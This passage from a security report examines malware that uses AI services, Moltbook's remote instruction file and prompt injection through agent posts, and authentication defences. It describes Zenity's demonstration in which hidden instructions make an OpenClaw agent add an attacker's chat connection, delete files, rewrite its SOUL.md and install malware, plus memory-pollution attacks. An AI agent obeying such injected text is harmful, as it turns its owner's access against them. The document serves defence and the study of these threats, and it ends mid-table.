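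### NIK C2 and the victim's own key

NIK C2, which Talos described on 29 October 2026, uses OpenAI's models but doesn't receive its orders through them, so by a strict definition it doesn't belong with SesameOp. The implant keeps an encrypted connection to the attacker's own server and, as a fallback, polls over HTTP every 250 milliseconds (Raghuprasad, 2026, *NIK C2*). One of its commands lets the attacker send a request to an OpenAI model from the victim's machine and get the answer back. Attackers can use this to analyse stolen data during the break-in.

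The NIK C2 malware still deserves attention because it can use the victim's OpenAI account. Mascellino (2026), in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries*, reports that if the attacker supplies no key, the malware looks for one on the infected machine. It checks an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read and where developers often keep their OpenAI key. When the malware makes requests using that key, OpenAI bills the victim and records the requests under the victim's key. Talos considers this a deliberate part of the design.

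If malware sent requests from one of the company's machines using one of the company's keys, they would look in OpenAI's records as if an employee or an approved agent had made them. A rule that allowed only the company's own account would have blocked SesameOp's key, but it would let these requests through.

Talos says that OpenAI's billing and access records would contain nothing attributable to the attacker. But the infected machine still has to connect to the attacker's server to receive the command and return the answer, and the victim could detect those connections. At the fallback rate, a machine that polled all day would make 345,600 requests, which would be easy to notice if anyone counted them. The victim could also compare its OpenAI bill with the work its own programs had done. Keeping keys off machines that don't need them would stop the malware from using the victim's keys there,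 although an attacker could still use the feature with their own key.

The evidence of real use is stronger for NIK C2 than for CLOSEDQUORUM. Talos identified at least three versions and found an active server. The name on the server's security certificate, which identifies the server when an encrypted connection begins, matched text inside the implant. From this, Talos concluded with moderate confidence that NIK C2 is a working system and not just a proof of concept. Mascellino doesn't report how many victims NIK C2 has had or whether an attacker has ever used a victim's key.

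Talos also argues that analysing stolen data on the spot removes a delay that used to give defenders time to detect an attack. That seems likely when an attacker has to sort through a lot of data, but an attacker who steals a working password can use it without a model.

### Demonstrations by security companies

Security vendors have demonstrated that other AI products could carry an attacker's messages. Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) showed that malware could use assistants with web access, including Grok and Microsoft Copilot, as relays without signing in to an account. Darktrace's *Living off the AI* (November 2026) showed that Claude Code's memory stores could serve as a covert command channel.

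Both companies sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in new threats. That doesn't make their demonstrations wrong, but the demonstrations only show what is possible, not what attackers do.

### How the cases compare

The known cases probably give a skewed picture of how such channels are discovered. Researchers who search files will mostly find malware that leaves recognisable traces in them, and no comparison can include channels that nobody has noticed.

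| Case | AI endpoint | Whose account | Found in use? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | Genuine (OpenAI), as a message store | One that the attacker is believed to have used | Yes, in an intrusion that had lasted months | Unusual libraries in developer tools |
| Akamai's sample | Imitated, on Tencent Cloud | No AI account | Working malware with older variants; no victim named | A file that scanners already flagged; the request format then showed the imitation |
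| Dental clinic botnet | Possibly imitated | No AI account for the check-ins | Yes, on eight computers | Logs of the attacker's sessions |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Genuine, up to four model providers | Meant for each operator's own; the sample had placeholders | Not confirmed | Traces of AI use in file information |
| NIK C2 | Genuine (OpenAI), but not the control channel | The attacker's or the victim's | Active server and samples; number of victims unknown | Samples, and a server certificate that matched them |
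| Demonstrations by Check Point Research and Darktrace | Genuine | None needed in Check Point's case | Only demonstrated | The companies published their own work |

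## Authorised agents that poll and receive hostile instructions

An approved agent can receive hostile instructions without any change to its program, its schedule or the endpoint it contacts. The best-documented example is Moltbook, a social network for agents, whose users deliberately set their agents to visit the site and act on what they found there. The site launched on 28 January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. Agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts, while people are only supposed to watch.

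### The instruction to fetch and follow

A user signs an agent up to Moltbook by sending it a link to skill.md, a file on the site. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for doing something new with an OpenClaw agent. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) reproduces parts of the file as it stood on 30 January. Under its instructions, the agent was to register an account and add a task to its own heartbeat list. If at least four hours had passed since the last check, the agent was to fetch heartbeat.md from moltbook.com, "follow it" and record the time.

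The list on the user's machine therefore only pointed to a file of tasks on Moltbook's server, and whoever controlled the server could change those tasks between checks. Installation also saved a copy of heartbeat.md on the machine, but the recurring task fetched the live version.

An agent can take part in Moltbook without this arrangement. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers wrote their own checklist and had OpenClaw run it every 20 minutes for a week. Their agents still contacted Moltbook for notifications and comments but took their tasks from the researchers' checklist.

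### Four hours or thirty minutes

Willison's copy of the instruction has agents check in at intervals of four hours or more, whereas Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* gives 30 minutes. Both figures are correct for their dates, because the site shortened the interval on 5 February. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found the change by comparing archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files. Zenity's account is undated, but it can't be earlier than mid-February because it mentions posts that had stayed at the top of a feed for over 17 days.

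How often an agent fetches Moltbook's file depends on two timers. OpenClaw's heartbeat wakes the agent every half hour, and the Moltbook entry on the agent's list then determines whether a check is due. Under the January wording, an agent on default settings woke 48 times a day but fetched the file at most six times. Under the February wording, almost every heartbeat could lead to a fetch. Because the entry was on users' own machines, agents that joined in January may have kept the longer interval until they or their users edited the entry.

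Fetching the file is also different from reading the feed. In the version Zenity Labs describes, agents were supposed to check direct messages at every heartbeat but the feed only every few hours. Zenity nevertheless says agents requested new posts in each cycle. Agents probably differed in how often they checked the feed, so defenders shouldn't treat either interval as a fixed signature of Moltbook traffic.

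### When someone changes the instruction file

The site's owner, or an intruder who has taken over the site, could rewrite heartbeat.md and reach every agent that fetches it. Willison warned of this two days after the launch. Irregular compares it to a supply-chain attack, in which a trusted supplier's update harms all its customers at once.

The six changes that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied were ordinary decisions by the site's owner, but they give some idea of how much an edit can change agents' behaviour. Around 1 March, Moltbook replaced its eight-step checklist with a four-step one and told agents not to post merely because time had passed. Average daily posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616.

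The paper attributes the fall directly to the new instruction, but its data can't support that claim. It has only four days of data after the change and no comparison group of agents that kept the old file. Many agents were also leaving the site. Of those that had taken at least five actions, 92.7% had become inactive by two days before the study ended. The new instruction probably had some effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

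A hostile edit to heartbeat.md would leave the agent's request unchanged, with the same address, file name and schedule. The evidence would be in the reply, so a defender could save each version of the file and compare it with the last. Public archives are too infrequent to replace these saved copies. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 12 archived copies over about five weeks, roughly one every three days, and an intruder could publish and remove a hostile version between them. Agents that work from a local file, as those in the week-long study did, avoid such edits but can still receive hostile posts.

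### When an agent obeys a post

Any member of the site can instead attempt prompt injection through a post, without changing the instruction file. This works because the model receives the user's requests and the post's text together.

Moltbook agents had many chances to read such posts. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) classified 228,684 posts from the site's first 17 days and labelled 3,378 (1.48%) as malicious. These included instructions to run commands on the agent's machine and attempts to collect passwords. At that rate, an agent that checked the site 48 times a day and read 15 new posts each time would see about 11 malicious posts a day.

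The true rate is uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 7.2% of their sample malicious, but they included comments, covered a longer period and used an automatic classifier to extend human labels to the whole sample. 10a Labs' lower figure is probably more reliable for posts, because a cybersecurity specialist reviewed the posts its classifier had flagged as malicious. Both figures measure exposure and don't show how many agents obeyed.

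Filtering out everything that looks like an instruction would remove many posts on Moltbook. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found language that could prompt an agent to act in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. Much of this language is presumably harmless, such as one agent telling others how to set up a tool.

Trusting only familiar accounts would have been risky too. Four days after the launch, journalists reported that a misconfigured database had exposed 1.5 million agents' API keys, which anyone could use to post as those agents. TechRadar reports that Moltbook went offline, fixed the fault and reset the keys.

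The harm may also come well after the poll. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) tested a January version of OpenClaw in which heartbeats shared a session with the user's conversation. Text the agent read in the background could enter that session and later the agent's long-term memory. A post read overnight could therefore affect a task the user sets the next morning, and an investigator who examined only the most recent poll would miss the cause.

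### Zenity's test with harmless links

Zenity Labs, the research arm of an AI security company, tested whether posts could get other people's agents to act. It published posts with a link to a page it controlled, which recorded each visitor's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 unique addresses in more than 70 countries. The United States accounted for 468 of the addresses.

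Zenity describes these addresses as over 1,000 agents, though its conclusion refers to "hundreds" of active agents. Counting addresses can understate the number of agents, because several in one office or home can share an address, or overstate it, because a laptop that moves between networks can appear under several. The locations are approximate, since an agent on a rented server appears wherever the server is. Zenity says it recorded only agents that followed its links, but doesn't explain how it excluded curious people or automated web crawlers.

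Zenity calls its measurement a lower bound, which is probably right for the number of agents the posts reached, because an agent that read a post but ignored the link left no trace on Zenity's page. Many other agents would never have seen the post, because spam pushed new posts out of view within roughly five to ten minutes. An agent that checks the feed every 30 minutes has only about a 17% to 33% chance of checking while a given post is visible. A post that stayed visible longer could have reached many more agents.

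The same gap in the data makes it impossible to calculate an obedience rate. Zenity knows roughly how many agents followed the link but not how many read the posts and declined.

A visit is also weak evidence of obedience. Opening links is a normal part of reading a social feed, and many owners would be content for their agents to do it. The experiment shows that a stranger's post can cause machines around the world to make a web request their owners didn't specifically ask for, but not that the same agents would have run a command or handed over a password. Zenity correctly argues that an attacker could have used more harmful instructions, but a model may be more careful with those.

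Even a harmless visit reveals the machine's address to a stranger and brings another page of untrusted text into the agent's context. A defender who logged both the posts and the agent's requests could match the link in the post to the visit that followed. In a network log alone, the visit would look like ordinary browsing.

### A chat connection the owner never added

A hostile message can have a more lasting effect if it changes whom the agent obeys. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* demonstrates this with an employee who has connected OpenClaw to the company's chat and document services. While working on a task, the agent reads a document containing hidden instructions, which cause it to add a new chat connection that the attacker controls. OpenClaw takes orders by chat, so the attacker can then instruct the agent directly, without the document.

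In the demonstration, the attacker used the connection to copy and delete files. They also had the agent alter SOUL.md, a file that shapes its behaviour in every session, and eventually installed conventional malware. The owner had approved the agent and its access, and the attack relied on features that worked as designed. *OpenClaw or Open Door?* (Underhill, 2026) reported the finding on 4 February.

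Authentication helps little after the change. The attacker's account is now on the list of accounts the agent accepts, so the attacker's messages pass the check.

Zenity says the attack triggered no alerts, but it left a connection in the agent's settings that the owner hadn't created. Comparing the settings with an earlier copy would reveal it. If the company doesn't use that chat service, its network log should also contain an unfamiliar destination. Deleting the connection wouldn't end the attacker's influence, which persisted through the altered SOUL.md and a scheduled task that kept rewriting it. A rule preventing the agent from changing whom it obeys would have blocked the attack at the first step.

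Zenity doesn't say how often the attack succeeds, but it claims that changing the model makes little difference. Other work suggests the general method is common. MITRE (2026), which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue, lists changes to an agent's configuration among the techniques it saw repeatedly in its OpenClaw investigations. Irregular describes a simpler version, in which an agent copies a malicious post into its own heartbeat list.

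### Users opted in, and agents can decline

There is a reasonable case for platforms like Moltbook. Users choose to connect their agents, and an agent can decline to do what a post asks. According to Zenity Labs, Moltbook's heartbeat file also described the heartbeat as a reminder rather than a strict rule. If this is all true, Irregular's comparison of the site to an "opt-in botnet" is too harsh, because a botnet's machines carry out its operator's orders.

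Users do opt in, but they consent to less than it seems. A user sends the agent a link, and the agent reads the file and joins by itself, so the user may never see the fetch-and-follow instruction. Moltbook asks a person to verify the agent by email and a post on X, which ties the account to someone but doesn't show that they read the file. Agreeing to let an agent read strangers' posts also doesn't mean agreeing to let it obey them.

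ClawHub, a registry of OpenClaw skills, gives users a better basis for consent. Its scanner flagged the fetch-and-follow entry in *Molt Skills* because it creates a recurring routine that takes instructions from a remote source. ClawHub advises users to turn the routine on only if they want the agent to take part autonomously.

An agent reads the mildly worded reminder only after firmer instructions. OpenClaw instructs the model to follow its heartbeat list strictly, and the list includes an instruction to fetch Moltbook's file and follow it. How agents behaved in practice is less clear. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents ignored general advice but acted on explicit steps. For example, after the March redesign made upvoting an explicit step, the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%.

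That is a small rise. The same redesign also made replying to activity on an agent's own posts the top priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. The strongest result in the paper is an 88% fall in new agents' first-day actions after Moltbook capped them. If the server enforced the caps, that fall isn't evidence that agents obeyed the file. The defence is partly right, because the file didn't give Moltbook's owner reliable control over agents.

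When Zenity ran laboratory tests on a copy of the feed, its agents largely ignored simple prompt injections. But an attacker can also send a believable request through a normal channel, with no hidden instructions for a filter to find. The Hacker News (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Varonis call this "agent phishing".

An attacker also doesn't need every agent to obey. An agent that saw 11 malicious posts a day and refused 99% of them would still act on one about every nine days. An attacker whose post reached thousands of such agents would succeed sooner.

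The harm a hostile instruction can do depends on what the agent can access. An agent that has only a Moltbook account and runs on an isolated machine can do little harm beyond posting something foolish. The same agent with access to its owner's email and files could do serious damage. Irregular recommends isolated environments for this reason, but warns that isolation doesn't help much if the agent still holds powerful passwords or keys. It proposes limited, short-lived credentials and explicit approval for sensitive actions.

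### What Moltbook and OpenClaw have changed

Moltbook's changes have mostly dealt with spam and identity. On 25 February it began asking agents to solve a maths puzzle before their posts became publicly visible. Over the next week, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook loosened its rules on following other agents at the same time, so Zerhoudi and colleagues' data can't isolate the puzzle's effect. Solving a puzzle also doesn't show what a poster intends, and 10a Labs notes that people could get past the site's posting check by hand or with a language model.

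The March redesign changed the contents of heartbeat.md but left the file on Moltbook's server. Meta then confirmed on 10 March that it was buying the site. The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions* quotes a Meta executive, Vishal Shah, as saying that existing users could keep using Moltbook for now and that its registry ties verified agents to human owners. That link helps to trace abuse, but it doesn't entitle an owner to instruct anyone else's agent.

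The sale also shows that control of an instruction file can change hands. A user who joined in January agreed to follow a file controlled by Moltbook's founders. After the sale, an agent with the same entry on its list would take its tasks from a file controlled by Meta, without the user making any new decision.

OpenClaw's changes bear more directly on hostile instructions. Several concern the settings that determine whom the agent obeys and what it may do:

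- Version 2026.3.24 closed a gap that let a connected program with limited rights change which accounts a chat channel accepts, according to OSV's *OpenClaw*, an entry in a public database of software flaws.
- Version 2026.4.20 stopped a prompt-injected model from using OpenClaw's settings tool to change several protected settings, including those for isolation and plugins. Another OSV entry headed *OpenClaw* rates the flaw as medium severity.
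- Version 2026.4.23 reversed the approach. The tool had worked from a list of forbidden settings, and new settings had outgrown the list. It now refuses any change that isn't on a list of permitted ones, as OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* explains.

The last change is the most useful against attacks like Zenity's, because a setting that nobody thought to list is now protected by default. However, the advisory concerns changes made through one tool, and an agent that can also edit files or run commands may be able to change the same settings another way. An owner should therefore store the settings where the agent's account can't write.

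The Hacker News reports that version 2026.4.23 also moved contact names and location labels out of the main prompt and into a separate channel for untrusted data. The security company Imperva had found that OpenClaw mixed these details with the rest of the prompt, and found the same pattern in other personal assistants. An earlier proposal from 16 February would remove heartbeats from the session record when there is nothing to report. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* points out that this would not remove the wider risk to the agent's memory.

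OpenClaw's security guidance assumes that each installation has one trusted operator, and says that the software isn't designed to separate hostile users who share an agent. When an agent reads Moltbook, a model with the operator's access processes text written by strangers, even though those strangers have no account on the agent.

Prompt injection is only part of OpenClaw's security record. An October study, *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026), found that 16.7% of the weaknesses it classified were injection-related, though this counts reported flaws rather than attacks. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, November 2026) described skills that posed as useful tools and installed password stealers and other malware. Someone who installs one of these runs the attacker's code directly, so OpenClaw's new limits on what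 the model can change would offer little protection.

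## What authentication proves about a polling agent

A polling agent can pass every login check and still follow instructions in a stranger's post on Moltbook, because login checks don't examine the text the agent receives afterwards. Authentication is still useful, but "authenticated" can mean four different things, and a check that establishes one may not establish the others.

| Question | What answers it | What remains unknown |
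|---|---|---|
| Is this the real server? | A TLS server certificate | Who wrote the data the server passes on |
| Which account is calling? | An API key or OAuth token | Whether the account's owner is the one using it |
| Which program on which machine is calling? | Mutual TLS with a workload identity, such as SPIFFE | Whether someone has taken over the program or misled it |
| Which person is giving orders through the server? | That person's sign-in, ideally from a known device | Whether the person may give this order |

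The polling program usually checks only the server's certificate. Any checks on the account, the program or the person happen on the server, so the machine's owner has to rely on the server's records for the results.

### TLS and the real server

TLS is the protocol that encrypts HTTPS traffic. When an agent connects to api.anthropic.com, the server sends a certificate, which pairs the server's name with a public key. The certificate carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organisation that software makers trust to check who controls a name. The agent's software checks the signature, the name and the validity dates. The server then signs part of the opening exchange with the matching private key, which an impostor with only a copy of the certificate couldn't do. The two sides also agree on fresh keys to encrypt the rest of the connection.

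Checking the server's certificate protects the agent from a fake server, but the real server may still deliver an attacker's data. SesameOp connected to OpenAI's real endpoint, so a certificate check would have succeeded.

A server's certificate is public, so a thief gains nothing by copying it. But a thief who steals the matching private key and can also redirect polling traffic could pose as the server and give false work to every agent that polls it. The thief could keep doing this until the certificate expires or the agents' machines stop accepting it.

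Many companies give their own proxy a similar power so they can inspect HTTPS traffic. They install a private certificate authority on their machines, and the proxy uses it to create a certificate for each site an employee visits. The agent then authenticates the proxy, which authenticates the provider. An intruder who stole the private authority's key could impersonate almost any site to those machines.

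### API keys and OAuth tokens

An API key is a bearer credential, so anyone who holds it can use it. A program sends the key with each request, and the server looks up the account it belongs to and applies that account's permissions. The key doesn't show which program or machine sent it. A thief can do whatever the key allows, from any computer, until someone disables the key.

Some providers let customers limit where a key works. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, a customer can list up to 50 addresses or ranges, and OpenAI then rejects API requests from anywhere else, even if the key is valid. This blocks a thief who uses a stolen key from an unlisted address, but it is less useful against malware such as NIK C2, which can use a victim's key from the victim's own machine. OpenAI checks the address a request has after passing through any office firewall or proxy, so it can't tell the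 infected machine from others that share the connection.

OAuth is a standard for issuing access tokens with limited powers. In a typical case, the process works as follows:

1. The program sends the user to a sign-in page, where the user approves certain kinds of access.
2. The authorisation server gives the program an access token, which covers only that access and often expires within minutes or hours.
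3. The program sends the token with each request, and the service checks that it is valid and covers the action.
4. When the token expires, the program exchanges a longer-lived refresh token for a new one, or the user signs in again.

Access tokens are usually bearer credentials too, but a thief has less time to use them. If a token lasts an hour and is stolen at a random moment, the thief has half an hour on average. A stolen refresh token is much more useful, because the thief can use it to get new access tokens until someone revokes it.

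Anthropic gives each session in a self-hosted environment its own OAuth token for model requests. If an attacker stole one of these tokens, the damage should be smaller than if every session shared the organisation's API key.

### Mutual TLS and SPIFFE

In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The key never crosses the network, so an attacker can't copy it from a request log, as they could with a logged API key. They have to take it from the machine. Storing the key in a security chip may prevent copying, but malware on the machine may still be able to make the chip sign things.

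A client certificate proves possession of a key, so its value depends on which programs can obtain one. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, deals with this problem. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, describe it as a framework for giving cryptographic identities to workloads, which are running programs. SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, checks the workload before issuing an identity:

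1. An administrator registers a name for the workload and the properties it must have, such as the user account it runs under.
2. A helper program on the machine proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is running on.
3. The workload asks the helper for its identity. The helper gets the process's properties from the operating system and compares them with the registration.
4. If they match, the workload receives a short-lived certificate and private key, which it can use for mutual TLS. The helper renews them before they expire.

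Someone who copies the certificate and key can use them only until the certificate expires, but an intruder who controls the workload can keep using each renewed certificate. Prompt injection doesn't require that much access, because the agent's process and user account stay the same when it obeys a hostile web page.

SPIFFE is most useful between services that one company runs, where the company can make every server check the identity. A public model provider is unlikely to know the name the company gave a particular build machine.

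Proxies that decrypt traffic complicate mutual TLS because they end the workload's TLS connection and open a new one to the provider. The provider is then connected to the proxy rather than the workload. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) proposes that the workload sign the HTTP request itself, so that the proof can pass through such a proxy.

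### Remote Control and the person at the other end

Claude Code's Remote Control has to authenticate a person as well as a machine, because someone steers the session from another device. Anthropic uses several short-lived credentials for the connection, each with a single purpose and its own expiry. Remote Control doesn't accept API keys, nor does it accept the long-lived login tokens that Claude Code can create, since those tokens can only be used for model requests. A thief who found an API key or one of these tokens could spend the owner's money on model requests but couldn't open a Remote Control session.

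By default, a signed-in claude.ai account is enough to steer a session. Trusted Devices, an optional beta feature, also requires that the phone, browser or desktop app be enrolled with its own credential and that the sign-in be no more than 18 hours old. If the sign-in is older, the user can confirm their presence with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey.

Anthropic lets users enrol a device only shortly after a full sign-in. A thief who had only copied a browser's login cookie would therefore probably fail, but one who could complete the full sign-in could presumably enrol their own device. The feature also doesn't help if the thief has the owner's unlocked phone and the last sign-in was recent.

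Sessions that were already running when an organisation turned on Trusted Devices remain unprotected until they end. An administrator who turns it on because of a suspected theft should also end those sessions. The owner of a lost device can remove it in the account settings, which revokes its credential immediately.

Sometimes the authenticated party is the agent itself rather than a person. Claude Tag, which takes requests from Slack, runs its channel sessions with no user account attached. A self-hosted runner records the Claude Tag agent as the session's owner, whoever sent the Slack message. An investigator who wants to know who made the request would probably have to look in Slack.

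### Signed requests from web agents

Many agents visit websites where they have no account. Website owners have usually recognised automated visitors by their IP addresses or by the User-Agent, a label that the visitor can fake. RFC 9421, a standard published in February 2024, defines a stronger method, which is to sign parts of an HTTP message. The Web Bot Auth group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is adapting this method for bots and agents.

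Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the group's draft protocol. By default, it works like this:

1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys in a directory at a fixed location on its own website.
2. The agent signs part of each request. The signature must cover the destination's host name or full address, the times at which the signature was created and expires, a fingerprint of the key, and the address of the operator's website.
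3. The website receiving the request fetches the directory, or uses a saved copy, and finds the key that matches the fingerprint.
4. The website uses that key to check the signature.

A successful check shows that someone holding a key from that directory signed those parts of the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An attacker can register a domain, publish a key there and produce valid signatures. The protocol is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them on later visits.

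The minimum signature also leaves much of the request uncovered. If it covers only the host name, anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same host until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, so someone could copy the signature from a harmless poll and use it to post something up to a day later. Agents can prevent this by also signing the method, the full address and a digest of the body, but the draft doesn't require them to.

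Someone who steals an operator's private key can sign new requests as that operator. The draft provides no way to revoke a key immediately. The operator can remove it from the directory, but a website may keep accepting it until its saved copy expires. In the draft's example directory, that takes up to a day.

The protocol lets a website identify its visitors, so it does little to help an agent tell whether a page is safe. If Moltbook adopted it, the site could recognise a returning agent more reliably than by its User-Agent, but the agent would still download strangers' posts. A website also shouldn't treat unsigned requests as suspicious, since most web traffic has no signature.

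### The standards in late 2026

The Web Bot Auth working group is behind schedule. Its IETF charter set an April 2026 deadline for sending its authentication specification to the body that approves standards, and an August deadline for a guide to good practice. Meunier and Major's draft, dated 1 September 2026, is only the first version under the group's name and hasn't reached the approval stage.

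Some of the design is still in dispute. In October 2025, Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, wrote that he and a colleague feared RFC 9421 signatures might not be secure enough for this purpose. They proposed tying each signature to its TLS connection, which should stop someone from reusing it over another connection. The September draft works entirely at the HTTP level and doesn't include this. The IETF (2026) agenda for the group's July meeting also allotted 40 minutes each to the signature draft and a separate proposal for authenticating bots anonymously.

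Companies began using request signatures before the standard was finished. A personal blog post, *web-bot-auth*, reports that OpenAI signs its Operator agent's requests and that Cloudflare, Amazon and Vercel services can verify such signatures.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In a paper NIST published in February 2026, Booth and colleagues propose a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. They ask how to link an agent's identity to a human's and how to restrict an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The first phase would cover agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would offer little help with a site like Moltbook.

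The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference talk for 10 November and still describes the demonstration project as planned. The project's web page, NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and says that more resources will follow on a rolling basis.

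The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to connect to outside tools and data, relies largely on OAuth for authorisation. Booth and colleagues note that its specification follows the draft of OAuth 2.1. If an agent uses MCP to reach its owner's mailbox and one of the emails contains a prompt injection, the mail server still returns that email because the agent's token is valid. If the token covers reading but not sending, the server can refuse when the misled agent tries to forward the owner's messages.

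### Restricting which organisation may be used

An attacker can pass a provider's login check without stealing a key, because anyone who opens an account can get a valid one. SesameOp carried its own key. The provider checks that the key belongs to an active account, but a company wants to know whether the account is one of its own.

Some providers make that comparison for the company. The company's proxy decrypts each request to the provider and adds a header (a labelled line of information) that lists the approved organisations. The provider then refuses any request whose credential belongs to another organisation.

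Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes one of the broader versions. It covers the website, the desktop app, API keys and OAuth tokens, and is available to customers with Enterprise plans or organisations in Anthropic's developer console. If malware at a company using it sent requests with an attacker's Anthropic key, those requests would fail with a 403 error, provided they went through the proxy.

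OpenAI's header covers less, because *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* tells administrators to apply it only to addresses at chatgpt.com. SesameOp used OpenAI's developer API, which is at a different address, so the header would not have stopped it. OpenAI doesn't appear to offer an equivalent header for the API. The IP allowlist doesn't help either, because it restricts only the company's own keys, not an attacker's.

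Support elsewhere varies:

- Google Cloud uses a header called X-Goog-Allowed-Resources, according to Google Cloud's *Configure organization restrictions*. Google Cloud designed it for company-managed devices that send their traffic through the company's proxy. A company that uses Gemini should test whether the restriction covers the particular endpoint its software calls.
- Microsoft's version can keep personal accounts out of Copilot, according to Trend Micro's *Adding tenancy restriction*.
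- GitHub appears with ChatGPT and Claude in *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation on adding such headers. A company worried about rogue runners would need to check that the restriction applies to runner traffic as well as to the website.

These restrictions depend on the proxy. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, written for its government product, explains that requests without the header are not restricted, so a laptop on a home network avoids the restrictions unless the company routes its traffic through the proxy. The proxy must also replace any copy of the header that a program supplies. If it only adds its own, malware may get through by sending a header that names the attacker's organisation. Ordinary traffic still works with this misconfiguration, so administrators have to test for it by sending a false header.

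ChatGPT's desktop and mobile apps accept only certain certificates, so administrators have to add the company's own certificate before the apps will work through a proxy that decrypts traffic. Companies also have to separately block the use of ChatGPT without an account, because there is no workspace to compare with the list.

The header has no effect on a provider that doesn't support it, so the company also has to block the providers it hasn't approved.

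### Gateways that hold the keys

A company can also keep provider keys off employees' machines by setting up a gateway, a server that holds the keys and forwards model requests. According to *OpenAI API proxy* (2026), a guide from the vendor QVeris, the gateway usually authenticates the calling program, checks the request against the company's limits, attaches the provider's key, forwards the request and returns the answer.

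Commercial gateways already handle authentication for AI traffic. Kong documents how its gateway can authenticate programs built with OpenAI's SDK before forwarding their requests. API7's *Route AI Traffic to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a gateway that holds a Google credential and uses it to obtain short-lived OAuth tokens automatically.

The gateway works only if the firewall stops other machines from reaching the providers directly. Otherwise malware can bypass the gateway. With both in place, malware can't use an attacker's key to connect directly, and it won't find an OpenAI key on a laptop. It may find the credential that the laptop's agent uses with the gateway, but an outsider can't use that credential if the gateway accepts connections only from inside the company.

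Keeping the keys in one place also makes the gateway a more attractive target. An intruder who took it over could use every key it held and possibly read every request that passed through it. The company should restrict who can administer the gateway and set spending limits on the keys.

Some agent features don't work through a gateway. Remote Control is unavailable when Claude Code sends its requests to any address other than api.anthropic.com. A company that doesn't want employees to steer sessions from their phones may welcome this, but one that relies on the feature needs an exception for the machines that use it. Self-hosted runners also need an exception, because they poll api.anthropic.com even if their model requests go to another cloud provider. Anthropic's organisation header is a good addition to these exceptions because it can still restrict the account when traffic goes directly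 to Anthropic.

### The same request with three keys

Suppose three programs on an office laptop send the same question to Anthropic's API, each with a valid key. An approved agent uses the company's key, an employee's script uses the employee's personal key, and malware uses a key from the attacker's account.

| Key | Network observer, no decryption | Key-holding gateway | Anthropic, without the header | Anthropic, with the header |
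|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's | Connection to api.anthropic.com | Authenticates the agent and attaches the key itself | Accepts, under the company's organisation | Accepts |
| Employee's | The same | Rejects the key, or sees nothing if the script connects directly | Accepts, under the employee's account | Refuses with a 403 error |
| Attacker's | The same | Rejects the key, or sees nothing if the malware connects directly | Accepts, under the attacker's account | Refuses with a 403 error |

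If the laptop connects directly, the network observer can't tell the three requests apart without decrypting them. Once the company requires a gateway, the approved agent's traffic reaches Anthropic from the gateway, and any attempt by the laptop to connect directly violates the firewall rule. The observer still doesn't know which key the program making that attempt was trying to use.

A proxy that decrypts traffic can compare the keys with the company's own. This separates the approved agent from the other two programs but doesn't show which of those is malware, since the company has no list of its employees' personal keys or an attacker's keys. The 403 errors are also identical, so an investigator has to find out which process on the laptop sent the request.

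If the malware finds the company's key on the laptop, however, Anthropic accepts the request with or without the header. A gateway would have kept that key off the laptop. If the gateway also required mutual TLS with a SPIFFE identity, malware running as a separate program would have difficulty passing as the approved agent.

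## How to establish who wrote an instruction

A valid TLS certificate shows that an agent's task file came from moltbook.com, but an intruder who took over the server could have written the file. TLS can't rule this out because the server has to hold its own private key, so whoever takes over the server can use that key too, according to a talk covered by the Linux news site LWN.

An author can sign an instruction file so that agents can check who wrote it even if the web server is compromised. A digital signature is a value computed from the file's contents and the author's private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The author signs the file on a separate machine, then uploads it with the signature. An intruder on the web server can still delete or swap files but can't sign a new one with the author's key. Web Bot Auth doesn't help here because it signs the agent's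 requests, not the replies.

### The five parts of provenance

Provenance is verifiable evidence of who wrote a message, when they wrote it, and whether anyone has altered it. An agent that acts on messages also needs to know who the message was for and what its author meant to permit.

| Part | What the agent can establish | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
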